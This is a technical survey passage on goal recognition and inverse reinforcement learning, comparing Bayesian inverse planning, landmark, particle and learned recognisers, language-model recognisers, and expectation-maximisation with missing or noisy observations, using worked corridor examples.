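*Bayesian inverse planning*, as Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe developed it, uses Bayes' rule and a model of planning to infer an agent's goal from its actions. Bui, Venkatesh and West had already used probability in this way in a 2002 journal paper, which handled noisy observations of a moving person. But their observer had to start with the policies, and other researchers estimated policies from large sets of recorded behaviour. In inverse planning, the observer derives the policies from the goals and a map, and so can also predict what the agent will do if a wall is moved.

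The 2006 paper assumes that the observer sees every state exactly and no actions. Its probability for a sequence of states, given a goal, is

$$P(s_0, \dots, s_T \mid g) = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \sum_{a} T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a)\,\pi_g(a \mid s_t),$$

leaving out the paper's separate symbol for the surroundings. This is the update above with a perfect view of states and a blank view of actions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add a noisy view of each state, and also a hidden plan that the agent revises as it goes, so their posterior sums over plans as well as states and actions.

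The 2009 experiments tested whether people reason in this way. In one of them, sixteen participants watched 99 short animations and rated how likely each goal was. A version of the model in which the agent may change its goal partway correlated at 0.97 with the average ratings. A simple rule based only on the agent's latest movement reached 0.96, so this experiment alone barely distinguishes the two. The difference was larger when participants judged what the agent had wanted at an earlier point, with correlations of 0.95 for the model and 0.91 for the rule. These correlations are good evidence about how people infer goals, but they provide no evidence about how often the method finds a real agent's goal, because the agents were animations following paths that the experimenters had drawn.

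These older papers remain the primary statement of the approach because they write out each factor in a setting small enough to check by hand, and because later work has mostly kept the formula and changed how its terms are calculated. Zhang, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition*, still cite the 2009 paper when they define the problem. Like Baker and colleagues, they multiply a prior by a likelihood for each goal on a list and divide by the total. They add a new way to calculate the likelihood for tasks that break down into smaller tasks, such as a meal made up of courses. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues replaced the noisily rational policy with a planner that does a limited amount of searching, but they combined the evidence in the same way.

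### Treating reports as exact

The most common mistake in applying the formula is to leave out the observation function. An observer who treats each report in the corridor as the true step multiplies the odds of R by 9 for every "right", instead of 2.85. After two "right" reports, this observer gives R a probability of 0.988 instead of 0.89, and so puts the chance of being wrong at about 1 in 80 when it is about 1 in 9.

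The gap widens as reports accumulate, because each new report of the same kind adds to the exaggeration. After four "right" reports in a row, the careless observer puts the chance that the goal is L at about 1 in 6,600, but the correct figure is about 1 in 67.

With equal priors, both observers favour the same goal after every possible trace, so counting correct guesses does not distinguish them. With unequal priors, they can favour different goals. If nine agents in ten head left, two "right" reports should raise the probability of R from 0.1 to 0.47, so L is still slightly more likely. An observer who trusts the reports completely would put R at 0.9.

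Methods that do not assign probabilities to observations can make the same mistake. In the linear-programming method of Meneguzzi and colleagues, setting the assumed noise level ε to zero forces the program to fit every observation into the agent's plan, even false ones. A positive ε lets it ignore some observations when finding the lowest-cost plan for each goal.

An observer can also make the opposite error by assuming that an accurate sensor is wrong 20% of the time. It will then assign a probability of 0.89 when 0.988 is justified, which is usually less dangerous but wastes evidence.

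### Calibration tests

An observer is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match how often it turns out to be right, so that goals given 0.9 are the true ones 90% of the time. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (2021) defines the calibration error at a stated probability $p$ as

$$\Delta_p = p - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{stated probability } p),$$

and a positive value means overconfidence.

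To run the test, the modeller needs traces from agents whose goals are known. Suppose there are a thousand agents in the corridor, half heading each way, with two reports for each. The two reports will agree in about 615 cases. In those cases the careless observer will assign a probability of 0.988 to the goal they indicate and expect seven or eight errors, but will make about 68. The calibration error at 0.988 is therefore about 0.10. In the other 385 cases the reports conflict, and the observer correctly assigns each goal 0.5.

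*V-ECE* (2026) splits the average error into an overconfident part and an underconfident part. In this example, the average is 0.06, and all of it is overconfidence. The split is more useful when an observer has several sensors and may trust one too much and another too little.

Calibration alone is not enough, since an observer who ignored the reports and always answered 0.5 would be well calibrated. Anschel and Keren also use the *Brier score*, which adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and the truth (1 for the real goal, 0 for the others) and averages them over time, so lower scores are better. On two-report traces, the observer who always answers 0.5 scores 0.5, the correct observer about 0.313 and the careless one about 0.325. The score ranks the three correctly, but the gap of 0.012 between the correct and careless observers is easy to overlook. Their *confident-and-wrong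 rate*, the share of moments at which the observer gives at least 0.92 to a wrong goal, is more sensitive. The careless observer does this on 6.8% of two-report traces, while the correct observer never does, because two reports can't raise its probability for any goal above 0.89.

Anschel and Keren used these measures to compare WoRD with a neural network that they had trained to predict the goal directly. In their simplest simulated world, the network identified the right goal at 88.4% of time steps and WoRD at 84.6%, but the confident-and-wrong rates were 24.7% for the network and 4.6% for WoRD. The network's two figures are inconsistent if they cover the same time steps, because it was wrong at only 11.6% of them. Either the measures cover different sets of time steps or one of them contains a mistake. It is plausible that the network is confidently wrong more often than WoRD, since this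 kind of training rewards it for putting all its probability on one answer, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

Averages can hide errors in this test too. Suppose the sensor reverses 5% of steps by day and 35% by night, but the observer assumes 20% throughout. After one "right" report, the observer always gives R a probability of 0.74, which is exactly how often R is the goal over equal numbers of days and nights. The correct probabilities are 0.86 by day and 0.62 by night, so testing day and night separately would show both errors.

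### Predicted and actual reports

Often nobody knows the agents' true goals, and a calibration test is impossible. The observer can still predict the next report and see whether it comes. Baker and colleagues predict future actions by averaging what each goal would lead the agent to do, weighted by the posterior, and the same average works for reports:

$$P(o_{t+1} \mid o_1, \dots, o_t) = \sum_g P(g \mid o_1, \dots, o_t)\; P(o_{t+1} \mid g, o_1, \dots, o_t).$$

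After two "right" reports, the correct observer expects a third with probability 0.89 × 0.74 + 0.11 × 0.26, or about 0.69. The observer who treats reports as exact expects it with probability 0.988 × 0.9 + 0.012 × 0.1, or about 0.89. Over a hundred traces that begin with two "right" reports, the second observer expects a third in about 89 and sees it in about 69, a shortfall that chance alone would almost never produce.

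*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) makes a similar comparison for regression models. It divides the actual squared error of the predictions by the squared error expected under the model, so a ratio above 1 means overconfidence. For the careless observer's prediction of the third report, the actual squared error is 0.256 and the expected one is 0.098, which gives a ratio of about 2.6. The correct observer's ratio is 1.

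A model can pass this check even if parts of it are wrong, because a wrong error rate for the sensor and a wrong one for the agent can cancel out in the reports.

### When the true goal is not on the list

The posterior probabilities of the listed goals always add up to 1, even if the true goal isn't listed. Suppose the agent in the corridor is looking for a lost key and is equally likely to step left or right. After a hundred reports, one direction will have been reported about eight more times than the other, on average. That difference gives odds of about 4,300 to 1 in favour of the end in that direction, so the observer becomes almost certain of a goal that the agent doesn't have.

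Even with a long list of goals, a method can miss the true one if it examines only part of the list. Zhang and colleagues tested their method on a kitchen with more than a thousand possible meals. To save computing time, it draws up a shortlist of at most five goals and calculates the posterior over those alone. When the observer had seen the first 20% of the cook's actions, with none missing, the true meal was on the shortlist in only 22.3% of cases. In the rest, the method divided its probability among wrong meals. After 60% of the actions, the shortlist contained the true meal 99.8% of the time. Anschel and Keren's method, WoRD, also needs a list in advance. They report that it becomes less certain when the true destination is missing from the list, while an older method based on separate filters for each destination commits to a wrong one.

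A list of possible goals that is too narrow also distorts the estimate of how rational the agent is. Baker and colleagues' simplest model allowed each agent only one fixed goal, so it had to treat detours as noise. It matched people's ratings best with $\beta = 0.5$. The model that allowed goals to change did best with $\beta = 2$, because it could treat the same detours as sensible behaviour.

Normalising the weights discards the information an observer needs to detect a bad list of candidate goals. The sum of the unnormalised weights is the probability of the whole trace under the model, which the observer can compare with its probability under another model. Baker and colleagues compared models this way on their own animations. In the experiment where agents repeatedly detoured through the same spot, a model with subgoals gave the paths a log probability of −236.5, compared with −294.3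 for a model with changing goals and −457.2 for one with a single fixed goal. In each experiment, the model that explained the paths best also agreed most closely with the participants.

A modeller can build the same comparison into the list by adding a "none of these" entry with its own policy. In the corridor, suppose this entry represents an agent that steps at random, and its prior is only 1%. After 54 "right" and 46 "left" reports, its posterior is about 99%. The entry works here because the key-seeker does step at random. It would not detect an agent heading for a door halfway along the right side of the corridor, because that agent behaves just like one heading for R until it reaches the door.

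## Recognising goals in larger problems

The exact update keeps one weight for every combination of state and goal, and outside small worlds there are far too many states for this. Each additional yes-or-no fact in a state's description doubles the number of states, so a hundred such facts give about 10³⁰. In a test problem of about this size from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, an intruder attacks up to ten computer servers in pursuit of one of 20 goals. Even if the intruder had only one possible action in each state, a single update could take 2 × 10³¹ multiplications. A computer doing a trillion per second would need more than 600 billion years.

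An observer that sees every state exactly can skip that sum, but it still needs a noisily rational policy for every goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tried to calculate the intruder's policies from a random sample of states. After five hours of preparation, their observer gave the true goal a probability of 0.05, the same as before it had seen anything.

Practical recognisers avoid working out a full policy. Some look at only a few plans for each goal, and others learn from recorded or simulated behaviour. Each shortcut relies on assumptions about the trace, so a method that copes well with missing actions may do badly when the trace includes actions that never happened.

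### Comparing the costs of plans

A planner is a program that searches for a cheap sequence of actions leading to a goal, usually after examining only a tiny fraction of the states. Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner turned planners into goal recognisers in two papers from 2009 and 2010. In the 2010 version, the planner looks for two plans for each goal $g$: the cheapest one that contains the observed actions in the right order, and the cheapest one that does not. If these cost $c_g(O)$ and $c_g(\bar{O})$, the probability of the observations is

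$$P(O \mid g) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-\beta\,[c_g(\bar{O}) - c_g(O)]\big)},$$

where a larger $\beta$ again means an agent that more strongly prefers cheap plans. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior.

Suppose both ends of the corridor are $n$ steps away and the observer has an accurate report of one step to the right. For goal L, the shortest plan containing that step has $n + 2$ steps, and the shortest plan without it has $n$. With $\beta = 1.1$, the formula gives the report a probability of 0.10 under L. Every plan for goal R includes a step to the right, so the report has a probability of 1 under R, and the posterior for R is 0.91. The exact answer is 0.90. After two such reports, the exact method and the shortcut both give R a posterior of 0.988.

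This method suits cases where the observed actions are accurate but some are missing and the gaps are unmarked, because the planner fills in the missing actions. But it does not model sensor errors. Every report is treated as exact, so the conclusions are too confident when some reports are false. The observer also has to know where the agent started.

Zhang and colleagues use a similar comparison, but their second plan is the optimal (or most probable) plan for the goal, whether or not it contains the observed actions. They describe a case that shows why some comparison is necessary. As a numerical illustration, suppose the observed actions fit an eight-step plan for soup and a ten-step plan for stew, but there is also a four-step way to make soup that doesn't include them. Choosing the goal with the shortest plan that fits the actions would give soup. But a cook making soup would have wasted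 four steps, while a cook making stew would have wasted none. With equal priors and $\beta = 1$, stew gets a probability of 0.98.

Running a planner twice per goal is practical for 20 goals, but not for the thousand or more meals in Zhang and colleagues' kitchen, so they used a shortlist. They also tried a more detailed probability model that includes how the cook breaks a meal into tasks and orders the steps. After the first 20% of the cook's actions, with none missing, the detailed model ranked the right meal first in 10.5% of cases, compared with 6.0% for plan costs alone. After 80% of the actions, plan costs alone did better, with 91.3% compared with 80.3% for the detailed model, possibly because the planner returns the lowest-cost plan, which isn't always the most probable one under the detailed model.

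### Landmarks

A *landmark* is a fact that must become true in every plan for a goal, or an action that every such plan must include. In the corridor, every cell between the start and the right end is a landmark for R. In Blocks World, a standard test problem in which a robot arm stacks blocks, the arm can't put block A on block B without first holding A while B has nothing on top of it.

The simplest landmark recogniser scores each goal by the fraction of its landmarks that the agent has already reached:

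$$\text{score}(g, O) = \frac{\text{landmarks of } g \text{ reached in } O}{\text{all landmarks of } g}.$$

The method returns the goal with the highest score, or several goals if they tie. Finding every landmark can be as hard as planning, but fast approximations exist, and the observer needs to run them only once. Scoring takes little computation. In the Blocks World problems that Gusmão and colleagues used, with about 20 goals, 16 landmarks per goal and 15 actions, it takes fewer than 5,000 comparisons.

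The second scoring rule in *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* gives more weight to landmarks that few goals share, because they are more informative. In one of the paper's examples, an arm stacks lettered blocks to spell RED, BED or SAD. Putting E on D is necessary for both RED and BED, but only RED requires R on top of E.

These scores aren't probabilities, and they never go down. Suppose the observer sees the corridor agent take two steps right and then three steps left, ending at cell −1. The agent has reached two landmarks for R and only one for L, so the recogniser chooses R, but the exact calculation gives L a probability of 0.9. A single false report has only a limited effect, though, because it adds one landmark to the wrong goal without ruling out the right one.

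### Sampling plans

Methods based on complete plans have trouble with agents that fail. In one of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' mazes, an agent wants a blue gem behind locked doors. It uses its first key on the nearest door and then cannot get through the next one. No plan leads from there to the blue gem, so a recogniser that requires a workable plan rejects the true goal.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues solve this with a particle method, which replaces the full table of weights with a limited number of guesses called *particles*. Each particle contains a goal and a partial plan for reaching it. The plan comes from a search with a randomly chosen limit, so it may lead to a dead end, as the agent's own plan might. At each time step, the method simulates the next action in each particle's plan, and searches further only if the plan has run out or something unexpected has happened. The observer then multiplies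 each particle's weight by the probability of the new observation given that particle. A goal's posterior probability is the share of the total weight held by particles with that goal. If a few particles hold nearly all the weight, the method copies them, drops those with the least weight, and can propose new goals and plans to restore variety.

With ten particles per goal, the method ranked the intruder's true goal first in 65% of cases after a quarter of the trajectory and 87% after half. In a taxi problem with only three goals, it ranked the true goal first in 67% of cases after three quarters. A comparison method given the complete trajectories in advance ranked the intruder's goal correctly every time from the halfway point, but at halfway it gave that goal an average probability of only 0.24. The particle method's average at the same point was 0.87, in line with its accuracy.

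The results depend on whether the assumed planner resembles the agent. When five people controlled the agents, accuracy after three quarters of the trajectory was 79% in the maze and 73% in a word-spelling version of Blocks World. Accuracy fell to 43% in the word-spelling problem when the agents used a much cruder estimate of their distance from the goal.

The particle method can use noisy observations of states if the observer knows the error rates and when each observation occurred. The main accuracy tests cut trajectories short but did not remove steps from the middle. A long gap in the observations could be a problem, since ten particles per goal may not include the route the agent took.

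### Learned recognisers

ToMnet, a network that Rabinowitz and colleagues presented in 2018, was an early attempt to learn goal recognition without a planner. Its *character network* turns each of an agent's past episodes into a list of numbers and adds the lists together. Its *mental-state network* summarises the current episode so far. Its *prediction network* combines both summaries with the current state to predict the agent's next action, the object it will consume and the places it will visit.

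In the experiment with single state-action snapshots from up to ten past episodes, the researchers left out the mental-state network. The agents had no goals. Each chose among five actions with fixed probabilities, whatever the state, and the researchers drew those probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter $\alpha$ controls how strongly agents favour particular actions. The exact prediction for action $a$, after the observer has seen it $n_a$ times in $N$ snapshots, is

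$$P(a) = \frac{n_a + \alpha}{N + 5\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, seeing an agent step left once raises the probability that it will do so again from 0.2 to 0.73. With $\alpha = 3$, the probability rises only to 0.25. ToMnet learned to approximate these probabilities from examples, so it could make sensible use of very little data. But the experiment tested whether it could learn habits, not goals. In the later tests by Nguyen and colleagues, it recognised about three in four of the searching agents' intentions. ToMnet matters today mainly for how it framed the problem.

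Amado, Mirsky and Meneguzzi (2022), in *Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning*, instead learn a table of action values for each goal. A program practises reaching the goal in a simulator for 500 episodes, with a reward of 100 for success and a discount factor of 0.9. With the simplest measure, the recogniser adds up the values of the observed state-action pairs under each goal and picks the goal with the highest total. If the corridor's ends were five cells away, one step right from the start would be worth 65.6 for R and 53.1 for L. These totals rank the goals but don't give probabilities. Another measure turns the values into policies and compares them with the observed actions.

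This recogniser scores each state-action pair separately, so it can ignore gaps in the observations. Missing states are a more serious problem, because the recogniser then scores each action as if it had happened in the most favourable state. In a grid where every action is the best choice in about half the states, precision (the share of returned goals that were correct) was 0.23, while picking one of the four candidates at random would give 0.25.

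### Noisy position measurements

Planners and value tables work with separate actions, but a camera following a pedestrian produces a stream of approximate positions. Anschel and Keren designed their recogniser, WoRD, for this kind of trace. It uses a *diffusion model*, a neural network trained to remove random noise. They add noise to recorded routes and train the network to restore each one, given its destination. The network can then turn pure noise into a plausible route to any destination.

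WoRD keeps separate candidate routes for each destination. When a new measurement arrives, it adds some noise to the existing routes and cleans them up again, nudging them towards the measurements each time. For a sensor that measures one quantity with standard deviation $\sigma$, the probability of the measurements $z_1, \dots, z_k$, given destination $g$, is then roughly proportional to

$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{t=1}^{k}\big(z_t - h(x^{(s)}_t)\big)^2\right),$$

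where $x^{(s)}_t$ is the agent's state at time $t$ on the $s$-th of $S$ routes. Strictly, this average is correct only for routes that the network generates without seeing the measurements. Nudging the routes makes every destination fit better, including unlikely ones, and this may partly explain why WoRD is slow to become overconfident.

WoRD identified the right exit at 71.3% of time steps at real roundabouts, where cars bound for different exits follow the same arc until they leave it. A neural-network classifier scored 63.4%, and a set of filters with a hand-written motion model scored 53.1%. For pedestrians at intersections, the figures were 65.7%, 57.1% and 31.4%, respectively. The tests used locations that were not in the training data.

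WoRD's sensor function $h$ must change smoothly with the agent's state so that the method can work out which way to adjust a route. A mask that completely hides some cells breaks this requirement. Anschel and Keren suggest replacing it with a smoothed version, which would only approximate what the observer sees.

### Accuracy as actions go missing

The usual benchmark includes full plans and versions with actions removed at random until about 10, 30, 50 or 70% remain. Gusmão and colleagues tested a landmark recogniser and four language models this way in four domains: Blocks World (20 candidate goals on average), a simple campus problem (2), package delivery by truck (7) and robots moving containers at a dock (7). The table gives the percentage of problems in which the returned set of goals included the true one.

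| Recogniser | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 100% | Goals returned at 10% and 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 44.8 | 59.4 | 69.0 | 87.4 | 98.8 | 1.3, 1.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3 | 68.5 | 76.7 | 85.6 | 96.9 | 4.9, 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3 | 37.1 | 45.5 | 55.0 | 78.5 | 4.6, 1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 44.3 | 31.9 | 36.4 | 37.5 | 44.8 | 4.1, 1.8 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0 | 7.0 | 6.8 | 21.2 | 24.5 | 0.1, 0.3 |

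GPT-OSS's large lead at 10% partly reflects how many candidates it returned, as the last column shows. It returned almost five of the 14.5 candidates on average, and a random choice of that many would include the true goal about a third of the time. Its precision was 27.6%, compared with 39.4% for landmarks. With the full plan, GPT-OSS had the higher precision, at 94.2% to 89.1%.

Amado and colleagues compared their learned recognisers with Ramírez and Geffner's planning-based one on thirty problems, ten each from Blocks World, the Towers of Hanoi puzzle and a grid. Each problem had four candidate goals, chosen to be hard to tell apart. Their "accuracy" also counts wrong goals that a method correctly rejects, so a single wrong answer scores 0.5 and the figures aren't comparable with those in the table. Recall, the share of problems in which the answer included the true goal, is closer to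 the table's measure. With 10% of the steps visible, recall averaged over the three domains was 0.97 for the planning-based recogniser and 0.83 for the policy-comparing measure. But the planning-based recogniser often returned nearly all the candidates, so its precision was only 0.32, while the policy-comparing measure's was 0.83. With every step visible, precision was 0.67 for the planning-based recogniser and 1.00 for the policy-comparing measure.

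### Language models as recognisers

Gusmão and colleagues gave each language model a formal description of the problem, the candidate goals and the observed actions, but no worked examples. Each model had to assign probabilities to the goals and then explain its answer. The models included GPT-5.4, OpenAI's most capable model at the time, and GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen 3.5-9B, which were small enough to run on the researchers' own machine.

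GPT-4o gained almost nothing from seeing the whole plan instead of a tenth of it. Its explanations often contradicted its probabilities. It once justified its choice by saying that no candidate goal mentioned a particular block, when several did. It also tended to favour the first goal on the list. GPT-5.4 reasoned more carefully about gaps in the observations but settled on single answers too early. In one problem, it inferred an entirely wrong stack of ten blocks even though every action was visible. Qwen often returned nothing, and one of its answers was only "You put x on table."

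Some of the errors may come from the prompt, which did not mention that actions could be missing. When an action is removed, the next one can look impossible because the list lacks the step that made it possible. GPT-OSS sometimes reasoned around such gaps and sometimes assigned every goal the same probability, while Qwen called one sequence impossible and refused to answer. The models in effect had to guess the observation function, and a prompt that described it might have produced better results.

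Gusmão and colleagues write that none of the models reliably improves as evidence accumulates, but GPT-OSS's rise from 67.3% to 96.9% contradicts this. They required the models to give probabilities before the explanation, so whether reasoning first would help remains untested.

### Wrong actions

Gusmão and colleagues left out false observations. Amado and colleagues used "noise" to mean bad actions by the agent rather than sensor errors. They made the agent take two bad actions partway through its plan and then find its way to the goal from there, which added four actions to the trajectory in total. The trace recorded these actions correctly. In the corridor, this kind of noise corresponds to the agent's 0.1 chance of stepping the wrong way, not the sensor's 0.2 chance of reversing a report.

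With half the steps visible, these detours reduced the average recall of the policy-comparing measure from 0.90 to 0.60, and that of the value-adding measure from 0.87 to 0.80. Amado and colleagues describe the planning-based recogniser as more sensitive to noise than the value-adding measure, but in their results its recall stayed at 0.97 and its precision hardly changed. Small differences within a single domain mean little, because getting one more problem right or wrong changes recall by 0.1.

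Recognisers that require every observation to fit a plan have particular difficulty with actions that don't belong in it. If a cook making soup picks up a plate, and no recipe for soup in the model uses a plate, a strict recogniser rejects soup as the goal. Zhang and colleagues extend their probability model to allow extra actions, which make soup less likely instead of impossible. This requires a planner that can insert such actions, and few exist.

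*Neuro-Symbolic Hierarchical Intention Anticipation in Human Behavior* (Soleimani, Chibani and colleagues, 2026) tested actual recognition errors, using 15,002 episodes assembled from short recordings of people. Each episode had about seven actions and one of eight possible goals, such as a morning routine. When the system received the correct name of every action so far, it identified the goal in 67.2% of episodes after a quarter of the actions, 77.5% after half and 81.4% after three quarters, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. Shuffling the actions makes little difference to how well the goals can be recognised, so the task depends mostly on which actions occur. When familiar activities served a goal they had never served in training, accuracy at the halfway point was only 53.9%.

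The researchers then replaced the correct names with the output of an action recogniser that was wrong 17.9% of the time. Accuracy at the halfway point fell by 10.2 points, whereas random errors at a slightly higher rate, 20%, lowered it by only 4.0 points. The recogniser tended to confuse similar-looking actions, and its mistakes could cluster within a single episode.

### Random gaps and systematic occlusion

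Soleimani and colleagues' comparison concerns wrong labels, but there is good reason to expect a similar difference for missing observations. Random removal seldom destroys all evidence of one kind. Suppose that only the last ten frames of a video show which exit a car takes from a roundabout. If each frame has an independent 50% chance of being lost, the chance of losing all ten is 1 in 1,024. If a parked lorry hides the exits, the observer loses all ten every time, even if it sees most of the journey. Watching more cars doesn't help, because the same part is missing from each trace.

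Removing observations at random also keeps some actions from late in the plan, when the agent's goal is usually clearer. A random 10% of a completed plan may include the final action, which an observer who has seen only the first 10% can't have. Results from randomly sampled observations therefore don't show how early a method can recognise a goal.

Systematic gaps can also mislead an observer who assumes they are random, as with the corridor sensor that lost only right-steps. None of the accuracy figures above comes from a test with such gaps, so a modeller who expects them should test on traces with the same places or actions removed.

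### Choosing a method

| What the observer has | Method to try first | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Any trace with known error rates, in a world small enough to list every state | The exact update | A policy for each goal |
| Accurate actions with unmarked gaps, and few goals | Plan costs | The starting state, and an agent that can still reach its goal |
| The same trace, but many goals or little time | Landmarks | A formal description of the actions |
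| Noisy views of whole states, from an agent that may plan badly | The particle method of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues | A planner that resembles the agent's |
| States and actions, with no written model of the environment | The learned values of Amado and colleagues | A simulator to practise in |
| Noisy positions at known times | WoRD | Recorded routes and a smooth sensor function |

The choice of method should depend first on the observation errors. If false reports are common, comparing plan costs without a model of the sensor will produce overconfident answers. The exact update or a particle filter is safer in that case because both use the probability of each observation. Both also suit scenes with a fixed screen, since the observation function can give a blank observation a high probability when the agent is behind the screen and zero probability elsewhere.

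Methods can also be combined. *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* uses landmarks to discard unpromising goals before a slower recogniser examines the rest. This filter needs a generous margin when many actions are missing. With only 10% of actions visible, the landmark recogniser's top choices left out the true goal in more than half of Gusmão and colleagues' problems.

There is little reason to prefer a language model when a formal description exists. With the full plan, GPT-OSS took 97.5 seconds per problem and landmarks took 2.5, with similar accuracy. Language models might be more useful where nobody has written such a description, but these tests did not examine that case, because every model received one.

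## Recovering a reward function from hidden and noisy behaviour

Choosing among goals works only if someone can list them. An observer may already know a taxi driver's destination but want to know how much extra time the driver will accept to avoid a left turn. That amount of time has too many possible values for a short list. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates such numbers from behaviour.

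In the corridor, suppose the agent gets a reward of θ for each step to the right and nothing for each step to the left. Under the model described below, it steps right with probability $e^{\theta}/(1+e^{\theta})$. An agent heading for R, which steps right 90% of the time, has θ = ln 9, or about 2.2, and an agent heading for L has θ = −ln 9, or about −2.2. The agent that steps at random while looking for its key has θ = 0. Since θ can be any real number, the observer has to consider every other value as well.

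### The standard problem and the maximum-entropy model

In the standard problem, the observer knows the states, the actions and the transition function, and has some of the agent's trajectories. Only the reward function is unknown. Most methods write it as a weighted sum of features:

$$R_\theta(s,a)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\theta_k\,\phi_k(s,a).$$

The modeller chooses the features $\phi_k$, such as "this move is a left turn", and the method estimates their weights $\theta_k$. Summing each feature along a trajectory $\tau$ gives the trajectory's feature counts, $f(\tau)=\sum_t \phi(s_t,a_t)$.

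Many different weights can explain the same behaviour, so a method needs a rule for choosing between them. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, looks for a probability distribution over trajectories that reproduces the agent's average feature counts $\hat f$ and is otherwise as spread out as possible:

$$\max_P\; -\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log P(\tau)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_\tau P(\tau)\,f(\tau)=\hat f.$$

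When each action has a certain result, the solution is

$$P(\tau\mid\theta)=\frac{\exp\big(\theta\cdot f(\tau)\big)}{Z(\theta)},$$

where $Z(\theta)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best weights are then those that make the observed trajectories most probable, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) sets out. A computer finds them by repeatedly moving θ in the direction $\hat f-\mathbb{E}_\theta[f]$, the difference between the agent's counts and the counts that the current weights predict. If taxi drivers turn left less often than predicted, the weight on left turns falls.

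When actions have random results, the original formula lets the choice of action depend on states the agent has not reached yet, which can produce policies that rely on lucky outcomes. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* describes the later "causal" version, which corrects this by making each choice depend only on what has already happened.

Economists independently arrived at nearly the same formulas. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) explain that economists attribute the apparent randomness of choices to information that the decision-maker has and the researcher lacks. With good records, the method can be used at large scale. The largest published application they know of estimated 360 million parameters from 110 million Google Maps trips.

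### Expectation-maximisation

If some steps are hidden, the observer cannot calculate $\hat f$, because the features of those steps are unknown. Knowing the reward would help to reconstruct the steps, but the reward is what the observer is trying to find. *Expectation-maximisation* (EM) starts from a guess at the weights, then alternates between reconstructing the hidden steps and re-estimating the weights.

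The expectation step uses the current weights $\theta^{(n)}$ to work out how probable each full trajectory is, given the trace $o$:

$$P(\tau\mid o,\theta^{(n)})\;\propto\;P(\tau\mid\theta^{(n)})\prod_t O(o_t\mid s_t,a_t).$$

It then averages the feature counts over all these trajectories, weighted by their probabilities, and over the $N$ traces in the data:

$$\hat f^{(n)}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{o}\sum_\tau P(\tau\mid o,\theta^{(n)})\,f(\tau).$$

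In the maximisation step, the observer refits the weights with the ordinary maximum-entropy method, using $\hat f^{(n)}$ as if it had been counted directly. The new weights change the probabilities of the hidden steps, so the observer repeats the expectation and maximisation steps until the weights stop changing.

For example, suppose the corridor's sensor never makes a false report but loses half of all right-steps and a quarter of all left-steps. The agent takes three steps, and the observer, who has a clock, receives "right", a blank and "left". If $p$ is the current estimate of the probability of a right-step, the hidden step was to the right with probability

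$$\frac{0.5\,p}{0.5\,p+0.25\,(1-p)}=\frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

The refitted $p$ is the expected number of right-steps divided by three. Starting from 0.9, the calculation goes as follows:

| Round | $p$ before | Probability that the hidden step was right | Expected right-steps | $p$ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.947 | 1.947 | 0.649 |
| 2 | 0.649 | 0.787 | 1.787 | 0.596 |
| 3 | 0.596 | 0.747 | 1.747 | 0.582 |
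| 4 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 1.736 | 0.579 |

It settles at $p = 1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.577, which corresponds to θ = 0.31. Starting from 0.1 leads to the same answer.

### Skipping, filling and averaging

EM averages over every way of completing the trace. The observer could instead leave the gap out, or fill it with the most likely step and treat that step as a fact. On the same three-step trace, the results are:

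| Treatment of the gap | The hidden step counts as | $p$ | θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip it | nothing | 0.50 | 0 |
| Fill it with the most likely step, starting from $p = 0.9$ | 1 right-step | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Average over both possibilities | 0.73 of a right-step | 0.58 | 0.31 |

Skipping does not account for the sensor losing right-steps more often. Filling exaggerates this evidence by treating a step that was probably to the right as if it certainly was. Only averaging finds the value of $p$ that makes the trace most probable.

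If the sensor lost both kinds of step equally often, the blank would carry no information, and averaging would give 0.5, the same as skipping. Filling would still go wrong. An observer who initially expected right-steps would fill in "right", estimate $p$ at 2/3 and take this as confirmation, while one who expected left-steps would arrive at 1/3. Skipping does badly when observations around the gap reveal the hidden step. If the observer also saw the agent at cell 1 after the third step, the hidden step must have been to the right. Filling and averaging would both give 2/3, but skipping would still give 1/2.

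In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Missing Data*, Mai, Low and colleagues (2019) compared skipping gaps with averaging over all possible paths through them, using 1,832 taxi trips on a network of 7,288 road links. They removed one continuous stretch from each trip, estimated the reward, and checked how probable the complete trips were under it. When each link had less than a 40% chance of being removed, the methods hardly differed. With longer gaps, averaging did best.

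EM did worse than skipping when the gaps were long. To save time, this version of EM considered only paths of up to five or eight links, and it dropped any gap that such a path could not span. Drivers who had taken longer routes therefore looked as if they had taken short ones. Averaging over a badly chosen sample of paths can evidently give worse results than ignoring the gap.

The better method of Mai and colleagues doesn't list paths at all. For a gap that begins at link $u$, it solves one equation for each link $s$:

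$$h(s)=\mathbf{1}[s=u]+\sum_{s'}h(s')\,P(s\mid s'),$$

where $P(s\mid s')$ is the probability that a driver on link $s'$ takes link $s$ next. The value of $h$ at the far end of the gap then serves as the probability of getting there by any route. Strictly, $h$ is the expected number of visits, which equals that probability only if a driver cannot return to the same link. This matters little for taxis on their way to a destination, but it could matter a great deal for a guard who walks up and down a hallway.

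### Listening to a patrol

A task in that kind of hallway motivated much of this work. In Shahryari and Doshi's 2017 experiments, the learner listens to the patrolling robot so that it can reach a target without being seen.

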